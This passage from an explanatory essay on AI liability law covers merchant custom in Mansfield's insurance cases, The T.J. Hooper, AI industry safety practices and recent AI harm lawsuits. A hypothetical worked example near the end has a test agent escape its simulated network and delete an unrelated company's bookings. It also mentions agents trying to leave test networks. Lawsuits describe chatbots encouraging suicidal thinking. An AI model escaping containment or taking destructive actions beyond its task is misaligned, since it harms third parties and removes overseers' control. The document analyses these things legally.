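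In May the underwriters asked the full court for a new trial. The report of *Gregson v Gilbert* (1783) summarises the arguments. Counsel for the underwriters said that the ship had three butts of good water and two and a half of sour when the killing began, and that the crew went on throwing people overboard after rain had supplied enough water for eleven more days. They alleged that the crew expected poor prices for the captives and wanted to move the loss onto the insurers. John Lee, the Solicitor General, replied for the owners that the law had already decided, "whether wisely or unwisely", that some human beings could be property, so the crew had thrown goods overboard to save the remainder. He denied there was evidence of any killings after the rain.

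The court ordered a new trial, for narrow reasons. The owners had pleaded that the dangers of the sea had made the ship leaky and slow, but the evidence was that the captain had mistaken one island for another. Mansfield gave great weight to this mismatch. He also gave weight to the killings after the rain, if they had happened, because he saw no necessity for them. Mr Justice Buller thought it dangerous to let the owners recover for a peril they had not stated. No judge is reported to have held that an owner could never claim for people his crew had killed. There is no evidence that a second trial took place, and the authorities prosecuted no one for murder.

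The only question before the court in the *Zong* case was which of two groups of Liverpool investors should bear a loss of £30 a head. The dead and their families had no claim, and none of the 208 survivors gave evidence. The amount of water on board mattered because it affected whether the insurance policy covered the loss. Counsel for the underwriters called the killings murder, but the most their clients could win was the right to keep their money. In *Somerset v Stewart* (1772), Mansfield had described slavery as so odious that only positive law, meaning law that an authority had expressly laid down, could support it. Neither side in the *Zong* case had any interest in reopening that subject, since both made money from slave voyages.

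The owners and the underwriters met all the conditions that made merchants' customs trustworthy in other insurance cases. They belonged to the same trade, understood its risks and set a price in the policy for each captive. If acceptance by both parties to a lawsuit were enough to make a custom the standard, treating people as cargo would have qualified. The limit on custom therefore has to take into account everyone who suffers the harm, including people who are not in court.

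Pressure for change came mostly from outside the trade, as Sharp and other campaigners publicised the killings. A footnote in the law report suggests that the case probably led to acts of 1790 and 1794, which allowed insurance on enslaved people only against listed dangers, such as the perils of the seas, capture and fire. Owners could no longer recover for deaths from ill-treatment, or for throwing people overboard "on any account whatsoever". But traders could still insure human beings as cargo, and Parliament did not abolish the British slave trade until 1807.

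No AI accident is comparable to this crime, but the case is relevant because it shows that two businesses can litigate a harm carefully before an able judge while no one in the courtroom has a reason to speak for the people who suffered it.

### Tugs without radios

Negligence law later gave courts a way to reject the practice of a whole trade. The leading American case was also about ships.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, set out from Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three coal barges. At about midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale blew up the next day, and two of the barges sank off New Jersey.

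The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast a forecast every morning and evening. The morning forecast helped persuade the master of another tow to take shelter, and three more tows followed him in. The evening forecast predicted worse weather. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither forecast because their radio sets were out of order. The sets belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor inspected them.

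In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit had to decide whether a tug owner could be at fault for not supplying a radio receiver when most of its competitors did not supply one either. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but he wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that "courts must in the end say what is required". A good receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave a tug's crew warnings they could not get any other way. The court held the tugs unseaworthy without one. It also found the barges unseaworthy because their pumps had failed in weather they should have withstood, so each tug was liable for only half the damages for its lost barge.

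The pedestrian needs a rule like this, because a judge who follows Hand can decide that reasonable care requires the better kerb sensor even if no grocer fits it, provided it works and does not cost too much. Judges have cited Hand's decision in some 250 later opinions, including in cases brought by outsiders. In 2020 a federal appeals court cited it in a suit by the neighbours of an industrial hog farm.

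*The T.J. Hooper* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. Hand said that custom could not excuse the tugs, but he also said there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not. He therefore did not need the broader rule to reach his result, and he admitted that his own court had sometimes encouraged the opposite view. The trial judge had counted the masters' private sets and found radios almost universal on coastwise tugs, which would mean that these tugs fell below the custom of their own trade. The parties were also not strangers, since the barge owner had hired the tugs and the cargo owners had hired the barges.

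Custom is still evidence of reasonable care under Hand's rule, and it is more useful to outsiders as a minimum than as a maximum. If most grocers fit the better sensor and this one did not, its competitors have shown that the precaution is practical and affordable. The pedestrian can rely on that evidence even though she never agreed to the custom. Her lack of consent matters only when the grocer cites the custom as proof that it owed her nothing more.

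### The case for deferring to custom

Epstein (1992), in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, defends custom against Hand, and his defence is strongest where the parties have a contract. A barge owner can ask for a tug with a radio. Suppose a radio costs $100 a year and prevents an average of $300 in losses to the barge. Both sides gain if the tug owner fits one and charges $200 more for towing. If tugs still go without, a likely explanation is that radios are worth less than they seem to a judge, perhaps because salt air ruins them. The tug and barge owners had their own money at stake and knew more about towing than a court does. A judge who requires radios anyway makes future customers pay for a precaution that earlier customers did not think worth buying.

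The argument does not protect the grocer from the pedestrian's claim, because she is not a customer and the price of a delivery does not account for her broken hip. Epstein and Hand disagree about what courts should do when a tug loses its customer's barge, but they agree much more closely about what to do when a business injures a stranger.

Even between contracting parties, the argument works only if they have had time to notice a new device and judge its value. Cheap, reliable radio was new in 1928, and a trade that had not yet considered radios would have looked the same to a judge as one that had considered and rejected them. This is a serious difficulty for AI, where useful precautions may be only a few months old. The customer must also understand roughly what is on offer. A grocery chain with its own engineers can test a steering system before buying it, but a chatbot subscriber accepts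 standard terms and cannot inspect the model. Despite having a contract with the developer, the subscriber has probably had no more influence on the developer's safety practices than the pedestrian has.

### What AI practice looked like in late 2026

A court has to identify a practice before asking whether it is fair to outsiders. By December 2026, AI companies and their insurers offered five main candidate practices.

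| Practice | Age | Uniformity | Who wrote it | Did likely victims have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | About three years | Common among leading developers, but with different terms | Each developer | Very little |
| Technical standards | Mostly three to six years | One text for everybody, though adoption is usually voluntary | Committees with many industry experts | Some, through consumer groups and officials |
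| Outside audits | Mostly under three years | Low | Auditors and the firms that hire them | No |
| White House Accord | About ten weeks | Six companies, with much left open | The companies and the administration | Only through their elected government |
| Insurers' conditions and exclusions | Mostly under three years | Growing, through standard forms | Insurers and the firms that draft forms for them | No |

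Anthropic published the first of the well-known safety frameworks in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. Developers use these documents to state which dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what safeguards they will add if they find them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish one. The frameworks are mainly about catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, so a judge would learn almost nothing from them about how often a pavement robot can acceptably misread a kerb. Developers can also rewrite them. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may make commercial sense, but an industry is a poor judge of its own diligence if one firm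 can lower its standard because another has.

Technical standards are the closest thing AI has to an established custom. UL 4600, on the safety of autonomous products such as driverless cars, dates from 2020, and ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations should manage AI, dates from December 2023. The ISO standard requires organisations to assign responsibility for their AI systems, assess the risks and keep records. But it sets no maximum accident rate, so a grocer could comply and still operate robots that handle kerbs badly. If a robot injured a pedestrian, the records might help the pedestrian's lawyer more than the certificate would help the grocer.

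Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies later agreed on dates, which appear in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. In early December,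 a witness on the Accord could therefore describe mainly what six companies had promised to do, not years of established practice like that which merchants could testify to in Mansfield's court.

The audits may differ. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer or what independence requires, so two developers could both keep their promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter entry requirements, but she is right about the gap. She also mentions an early attempt at a common product, in which the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, have combined an established type of security audit with a certificate called AIUC-1, which involves retesting agents every quarter. If enough companies bought the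 same certificate, courts would have a practice they could examine. But business customers are the most likely to ask for it, and they may care more about their own data than about pedestrians.

Insurers have a better reason to think about outsiders, because they pay when a client has to compensate one. An insurer might cover the grocer's robots only if they stop at any kerb they cannot identify. Such a condition would be good evidence that the precaution is practical, and the insurer would lose money if it were wrong.

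But some insurers have preferred to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Generative AI is software that produces content such as text and images. Such a clause could leave a company without cover when its chatbot defames someone, but it might well not apply to the robot's steering software. Standard forms can spread a practice quickly, as the Lloyd's policy did after 1779. Yet a court can learn very little about reasonable care from an exclusion, because the insurer may think the risk is high or may simply have too few past claims to calculate a price.

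### What can be insured

Insurance also affects which liability rule would be best for the people it is meant to protect. Many tort scholars argue that AI systems are so opaque that victims will rarely be able to prove negligence or a defect, and that commercial AI suppliers should therefore be strictly liable. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that this argument leaves out part of the cost. (Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.)

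He points out that many victims already have their own insurance. Suppose robots injure 100 people a year in a city, and each has medical bills of $20,000 that a health insurer covers. If only ten victims can prove negligence, the grocers' liability insurers would pay $200,000. Under strict liability they would pay $2 million for all 100, and the grocers would pass on the extra cost in their prices. Residents would then pay twice to insure against the same injuries, through health premiums and delivery charges. Strict liability may still make grocers more careful, but Geistfeld argues that it leaves potential victims better off only if the extra safety is worth more to them than the extra cost of insurance.

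How much the duplication matters depends on the injury. American health insurers can often recover what they paid from a victim's damages, which should hold down health premiums, although legal and administrative costs use up some of the money. Health insurance does not pay for pain, and few people are insured against false statements a chatbot makes about them. The argument also works best when victims and customers are mostly the same people. A pedestrian who never orders from the grocer is protected by strict liability but pays little or nothing towards it.

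Mansfield seldom had to think about any of this. His insurance cases were disputes over whether one trader had to pay another under a policy. In the robot case, the grocer and the developer may each have a liability policy and the pedestrian may have a health policy, and the court's rule will change the price of all three. Geistfeld's argument at least gives a judge a way to consider the interests of outsiders who took no part in the industry's practice, by asking what protection they already have and what more of it would cost them.

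### Contracts between firms, and everyone else

The AI disputes most like those Mansfield decided are between businesses. Suppose a developer learns in March that its software misreads dropped kerbs, but does not send a fix to a grocer that uses it until June. Their contract does not say how quickly the developer must act. If developers of such systems normally fix a known safety fault within two weeks, a court could reasonably read that practice into the contract. Both firms knew the business when they signed, and either can ask for different wording in their next contract.

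Practices of this kind can form quickly. Within about three months in 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to protect business customers against certain copyright claims over their AI models' output. Customers could compare the promises before they signed, and a supplier that refused to match them risked losing business. This is fairly close to how custom worked among merchants. But a shipowner in 1766 could offer his policy to dozens of underwriters, while a small grocer may have only a few suitable developers to choose from and no chance of changing their standard terms. A court should give less weight to a practice when one side wrote the terms and the other could only accept them.

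The two firms cannot reduce what they owe the pedestrian by making an agreement with each other. Lavy, Munden and colleagues explain in their statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce that businesses can divide AI losses between themselves by contract, while people with no contract depend largely on negligence claims. But the firms' contract can still affect whether she is paid. If the grocer has promised to cover the developer's losses and has no insurance for them, she may win against both firms and collect nothing.

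Premise 4 is therefore only partly true. Mansfield's use of custom succeeded in part because people in the insurance trade mostly imposed risks on one another and could renegotiate. A court can expect similar results in contracts between AI companies and well-informed business customers. When outsiders are harmed, the court would have to do more of what Mansfield did in *Grant v Vaughan*, when he refused to let a merchant jury's view of its own trade decide the law. But he replaced that view with a rule designed to keep bills circulating among traders. A judge in the robot case has to decide how much safety a business owes to someone who gets nothing from its trade, and *The T.J. Hooper* is a more useful precedent for that question than anything in Mansfield's insurance law.

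## What courts have decided so far about harm from AI

By December 2026, courts had heard claims from people who blamed AI systems for a child's death, a false accusation, a car crash or repeated job rejections. Any rule that judges make before legislators do will probably come from cases like these, but most of the rulings so far decide little beyond the dispute between the parties.

How much a ruling decides depends on the stage the case has reached. Suppose the pedestrian sues the developer of the robot's steering software, and the developer asks the judge to dismiss the claim before trial. The judge assumes that everything the pedestrian alleges is true and asks whether the law would then give her a claim. If the judge lets the case continue, the pedestrian has still proved nothing. Later, after seeing the evidence, a judge can grant summary judgment, which ends the case without a trial,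 if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. A jury decides who pays but doesn't give reasons for its verdict.

Only an appeal court's holding binds other courts. Many AI suits in America are in federal courts, which apply state tort law by predicting how the state's highest court would rule. State judges are free to ignore that prediction, even when it comes from an appeal court.

| Case | Court | Result | Does it bind other courts? |
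|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v Character Technologies* | Federal trial court, Florida | Most claims continued in 2025; the parties settled in 2026 | No |
| *Raine v OpenAI* and related suits | State trial court, California | Still in pre-trial organisation in August 2026 | No |
| *Moffatt v Air Canada* | Small-claims tribunal, British Columbia | Passenger won in 2024 | No |
| *Walters v OpenAI* | State trial court, Georgia | Summary judgment for OpenAI in 2025 | No |
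| *Benavides v Tesla* | Federal jury, Florida | Jury put a third of the fault on Tesla in 2025 | No |
| *Mobley v Workday* | Federal trial court, California | Discrimination claims continued in 2024 | No |
| Hotel-pricing suit | Federal appeals court, Third Circuit | Competition claims revived; ruling final in October 2026 | Yes, federal trial courts in its region |

### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

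Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024, after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida for negligence and product liability, among other claims.

The defendants argued that product liability does not cover ideas and expression, and some precedent supported them. Two mushroom hunters had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, and in 1991 a federal appeals court refused to let them sue its publisher under product liability law. The court reasoned that the book was a product but the information in it was not. The defendants also argued that a chatbot's output is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects.

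Judge Anne Conway provisionally rejected both arguments on 21 May 2025. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about ideas the chatbot expressed. She was also not prepared, so early in the case, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. According to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, many people read the ruling as a signal that developers may be unable to avoid product liability by calling a model's words protected expression. That reading is fair, but the "may" is necessary because the defendants could have raised the point again once there was evidence.

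A trial would also have tested the line between a product's design and the ideas it expresses. An age check is plainly design, but when a chatbot encourages a child's despair, its words are both expression and a result of how the company trained the model. If a court treated all such words as expression, product liability would have little effect in the cases where it matters most.

The parties settled in January 2026, before any court got that far. The defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The terms are undisclosed, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. An appeal might have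 produced a binding answer on the speech question, but the settlement left only one trial judge's provisional view.

The largest group of similar cases is now in California. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. The case is in California's Superior Court, a trial court, although *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) places it in the state's Supreme Court.

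In February 2026 the Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thinking. Coordination puts one judge in charge of all the cases before trial, so similar arguments should at least get similar rulings. Six months later Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

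One of the suits is closer to the pedestrian's position than *Raine* because the victim was harmed by someone else's use of the product. A former technology worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The bank that administers her estate alleges that ChatGPT had convinced him he was a warrior with a divine purpose. Soelberg's own estate brought a separate case in federal court, which a judge has allowed to continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The two courts could reach different conclusions about the same conversations, and neither would have to follow the other.

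OpenAI is asking a second federal court in Florida to decide the questions that *Garcia* left unresolved. A woman has sued the company over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT assisted the gunman. In a motion to dismiss that Mealey's (2026) summarised in October, OpenAI argues that communication is either outside product liability or protected by the Constitution, and that Florida imposes no duty to prevent other people's crimes. The judge in Tallahassee may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it, even though both apply Florida law.

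Some states have avoided the product question by using consumer protection law. Iowa and seven other states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Texas followed nine days later. They say the company misrepresented ChatGPT as safe. If they win, the rulings will be mostly about advertising. Such rulings would help a parent who trusted the company's assurances, but not someone like Adams.

Courts can move much faster when they only have to preserve the status quo. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco judge for protection from a former boyfriend who, she said, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. The order was temporary, and the judge did not have to decide whether OpenAI owed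 her damages.

### When the defendant goes bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company put its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. According to Mealey's, those with claims against it include Google, several law firms, a child with a pending lawsuit and two states.

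When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, the filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against it, but usually not those against other defendants. People with injury claims normally become unsecured creditors, who share what remains after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. They can still have a court decide what their claims are worth, but they may not receive the full amount.

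At an auction in early December, a company called Smirks and Pangs won the chatbot platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Suppose, for illustration, that $45 million is left for unsecured creditors owed $80 million. Someone with a $2 million injury claim would then receive about $1.1 million, unless an insurer or another defendant made up the difference.

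The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On those terms, the buyer would ordinarily not be liable for injuries that happened before the sale, but it could be liable for what the chatbots do afterwards. The exact effect on existing claims depends on the judge's order. A coalition of 31 states and the District of Columbia objected to the bidding process in October, but the judge approved bidding procedures on 4 November. The hearing on the sales was due on 7 and 8 December.

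Judges generally cannot ensure that a defendant has the money to pay damages, so a rule that makes developers liable is worth less when the developer is a young company with few assets. Garcia had also sued Google, and Conway had let those claims continue. Whether a victim collects anything may depend on having a wealthy second defendant like Google.

### Who answers for a chatbot's statements?

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and apply for the discount within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused the discount because its actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel.

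Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It reasoned that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that a customer has no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Other courts are not bound by the decision, but they may well adopt its reasoning because it is simple.

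In *Walters v OpenAI*, Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI for defamation, though he had never spoken to ChatGPT himself. A journalist named Frederick Riehl had asked the chatbot about a lawsuit over gun rights, and it invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled money. Riehl soon found that this was false and did not publish it.

In May 2025, a Georgia trial judge gave summary judgment for OpenAI in Walters's defamation suit, for several independent reasons. The judge thought a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could be wrong and he did not believe the output. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

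A difference in the facts helps reconcile the two results. Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, while the only person who read the accusation against Walters knew it was false. A case would be harder if an employer believed a similar invention about a job applicant and quietly rejected them. The warning on the employer's screen would count against an applicant who had never seen or agreed to it. The Georgia judge's other grounds would not help OpenAI much, since the loss would be real and the applicant might have better evidence of carelessness.

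### How a jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, neither of whom was in the Tesla.

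McGee accepted that he had been careless and settled separately. At the trial in *Benavides v Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control, and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash.

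In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share roughly $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict applies only to this crash, and other juries may divide fault differently. As with the verdicts on the Madeira voyage before Mansfield changed the procedure, other car makers cannot tell from it what to do. The jury may have thought Tesla should have limited Autopilot to motorways, monitored drivers' eyes or chosen a different name. Even a ruling on the appeal would leave some of this uncertain, because the Eleventh Circuit is a federal court and Florida's state courts could interpret Florida law differently.

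In *Benavides*, the driver's admitted carelessness did not end the claim against the maker, which is the most useful point for the robot case. A developer can be partly responsible because it should have expected careless users. So the grocer's failure to watch its robots would not necessarily free the developer from liability.

### Can a vendor be liable for how its customers use a system?

Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them rejected him. He is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, and he alleges that the software's screening discriminated against people like him. Workday did not employ anyone in these positions, so it argued that the discrimination statutes did not apply to it.

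In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed the main claims to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed the software part of their traditional job of choosing whom to reject. That made Workday different from the seller of a tool that only applies its customer's instructions. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let Mobley represent other rejected applicants aged 40 or over. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue.

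Neither ruling found that the software discriminates. The theory depends on the wording of federal employment statutes, which expressly cover an employer's agents, so a judge in an injury case would need a different basis for it. But the reasoning could influence negligence law by analogy. If the grocer lets the developer's system decide when a robot should stop, the grocer has delegated a decision that affects pedestrians' safety, and the developer can hardly say that it only sold a tool.

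The one appellate ruling in the table also concerns software that several businesses share. Hotel guests alleged that hotels used algorithmic pricing tools to fix room prices. A trial judge dismissed the claim, but the Third Circuit reversed, and in October 2026 it refused to reconsider. Federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware must now follow its reasoning about what such a claim must allege. The ruling is in a sense binding law about AI, but it concerns competition statutes, and the guests still have to prove that the hotels conspired.

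### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement

English courts have decided few AI liability cases, so a group of lawyers tried to answer the legal questions in advance. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026, after a consultation in January and February. Six barristers, including Lavy and Munden, drafted it with advice from eight other experts, mostly academics and practising lawyers.

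The Taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls is England's senior judge for civil appeals, and the Ministry of Justice supports its work. The Statement nevertheless has no legal force. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) describes the Taskforce's job as promoting the use of English law to govern technology, which is some reason for caution about its conclusion that English law can already deal with harm from AI.

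Judges may still adopt it, as they have done before. The Taskforce published a statement in November 2019 that treated cryptoassets as property. The next month, in *AA v Persons Unknown*, an insurer that had paid a ransom in Bitcoin asked the High Court to freeze the money. The judge agreed with the Taskforce's analysis, and part of a non-binding document became the reasoning of a court within weeks. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, says that courts have cited the Taskforce's earlier statements widely. (He was one of the eight experts for the new one.)

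Lavy and colleagues define AI as autonomous technology and cover harm that nobody meant to cause. They expect companies in the supply chain to divide losses mainly by contract, but terms of service can also affect users whom a system later harms. Ashley St. Clair sued companies owned by Elon Musk, alleging that their Grok AI system had created explicit images of her. In October 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the companies could pursue their claim that she broke her contract by suing in New York, according to Mealey's.

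Where no contract applies, liability in negligence depends largely on how specific a person's part in the harm was.

- **Careless users.** A radiologist owes a patient the same duty whether she reads a scan unaided or with AI, and cannot blame the software if she ignored an obvious error. In some circumstances a professional could even be negligent for *not* using AI.
- **Makers of narrow applications.** The developer of the scanning tool may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice.
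- **Developers of general models.** The company whose model lies underneath the tool is unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested properly.

A&O Shearman calls the makers of applications the "squeezed middle" because customers may sue them while the developers of the underlying models use contracts to avoid bearing the loss. The firm also points to a surprising suggestion that a developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates to address known dangers. On its own, this would reward developers who leave faults unfixed, although a developer that ignores a known fault has other reasons to expect a claim.

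Strict liability has a small role. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally applies when AI is part of a physical product, so a pedestrian hit by a robot in London could use it against the manufacturer, but someone hurt by a chatbot probably could not. Where the act does not apply and there is no negligence or contract, Lavy and colleagues accept that "the risk of harm lies where it falls" (quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), which means the victim bears the loss. The Law Commission is reviewing how the act should apply to software.

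Causation received more attention in the final version than in the draft. Normally a victim has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that if several careless companies contributed to one injury and nobody can separate their effects, a court may accept proof that each made a material contribution. Lavy and colleagues think a court might also extend the *Fairchild* exception for asbestos victims to opaque AI systems, but judges have so far used it only for personal injury.

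### Predicting rules before there are cases

The Statement resembles Mansfield's work in that it combines older decisions into general principles and draws on consultation with people experienced in the subject. The consultation was public, which improves on Mansfield's private conversations with insurance adjusters. But Mansfield announced his rule on disclosure to resolve a £10,000 dispute between Carter and Boehm, after a jury had heard witnesses and counsel had challenged each other's arguments. In July 2026, no lawsuit depended on whether the Taskforce was right about the radiologist.

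Writing without a case avoids the distortion that Schauer warned about and makes it possible to compare many situations at once. But invented facts contain only the difficulties their inventors thought of. In *Edie v East India Company*, Mansfield learned of his mistake only because the losing side came back with the earlier decisions.

The Statement is probably most like a good legal treatise. It sets out for judges where existing principles seem to lead, and it may save the parties in the first cases a great deal of research. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes it as an attempt at "some early legal certainty", which is about right. Insurers can plan around it to some extent, but it does not settle the rules because no court has yet followed it consistently.

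### A worked example: an agent leaves its test

Suppose a British developer is testing an autonomous agent on a simulated computer network. A mistake in the set-up lets the agent reach the internet, where it gets into the systems of an unrelated delivery company and deletes the company's bookings. Restoring them costs £60,000, and the company loses £400,000 of business in the meantime.

The developer cannot be liable for the agent as an employer is for an employee, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot itself commit a tort. The company cannot rely on the Consumer Protection Act either, because the agent is pure software and the victim is a business. The company therefore has to show that the developer was negligent.

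**Duty.** Anyone who runs a dangerous test normally owes a duty not to damage the neighbours' property, and the developer controlled this test. The kind of loss is a difficulty, because English negligence law is much less willing to compensate people who lose only money than those whose property is damaged. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), careless workmen cut the power to a factory. The owner recovered for the metal ruined in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not for the other work it could have done while the power was off.

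So it matters whether deleting data counts as damaging property. In 1991 the Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's criminal conviction because altering data had damaged the disks that held it. In 2014, however, the same court held in a civil case that a database is not something a person can physically possess. The company has a good argument for recovering the £60,000 and much of the lost business if the judge regards its servers as damaged, but otherwise it may recover nothing.

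To prove breach, the company can point to what a reasonable developer would have done before the test, such as checking that the network was really isolated, limiting what the agent could do and having someone ready to stop it. It does not have to explain why the agent acted as it did. Industry guidance and expert witnesses would help the judge decide what was reasonable. If the company had ignored warnings about a security weakness and the judge thought it a quarter to blame, a full award of £460,000 would fall to £345,000.

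To prove causation, the company must show that proper precautions would probably have prevented the damage. Experts might repeat the test with the missing safeguard in place, and if the agent stayed inside the network in 80 of 100 runs, that would be strong evidence. According to Mandagere, if the developer had carelessly failed to keep records, a judge could treat the company's evidence generously and the developer's critically.

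The developer might argue that the agent's own choice was the real cause of the harm. Lavy and colleagues compare an autonomous system to a child, whose deliberate act usually does not excuse the adult who should have been supervising. They distinguish this from misuse by a criminal, who can be held personally responsible. The maker of a kitchen knife, for example, is not normally liable for a stabbing.

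**Foreseeability** is the least settled step. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes Lavy and colleagues, who consider it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The outcome then depends on how a judge describes the kind of act. The event was foreseeable to almost any developer in 2026 if the judge describes it as "an agent does damage outside its test", but perhaps not if the description is "an agent finds an unknown weakness and deletes a delivery company's bookings".

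An older case supports the broader description. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The explosion that followed burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted the explosion. By the same reasoning, the delivery company should not have to show that the developer could predict the agent's exact route.

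But the judges in *Hughes* knew what kinds of damage a lamp can cause, whereas an AI system that invents its own methods may cause kinds that nobody had considered. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce concedes courts may find it difficult to impose liability for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further. The developer's records could weaken its defence, however. If its own safety tests had shown agents trying to leave simulated networks, it would struggle to argue that the event was unforeseeable. If it had run no such tests, the company would argue that a reasonable developer should have.

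## Which disputes reach judgment, and whether litigation improves the rules

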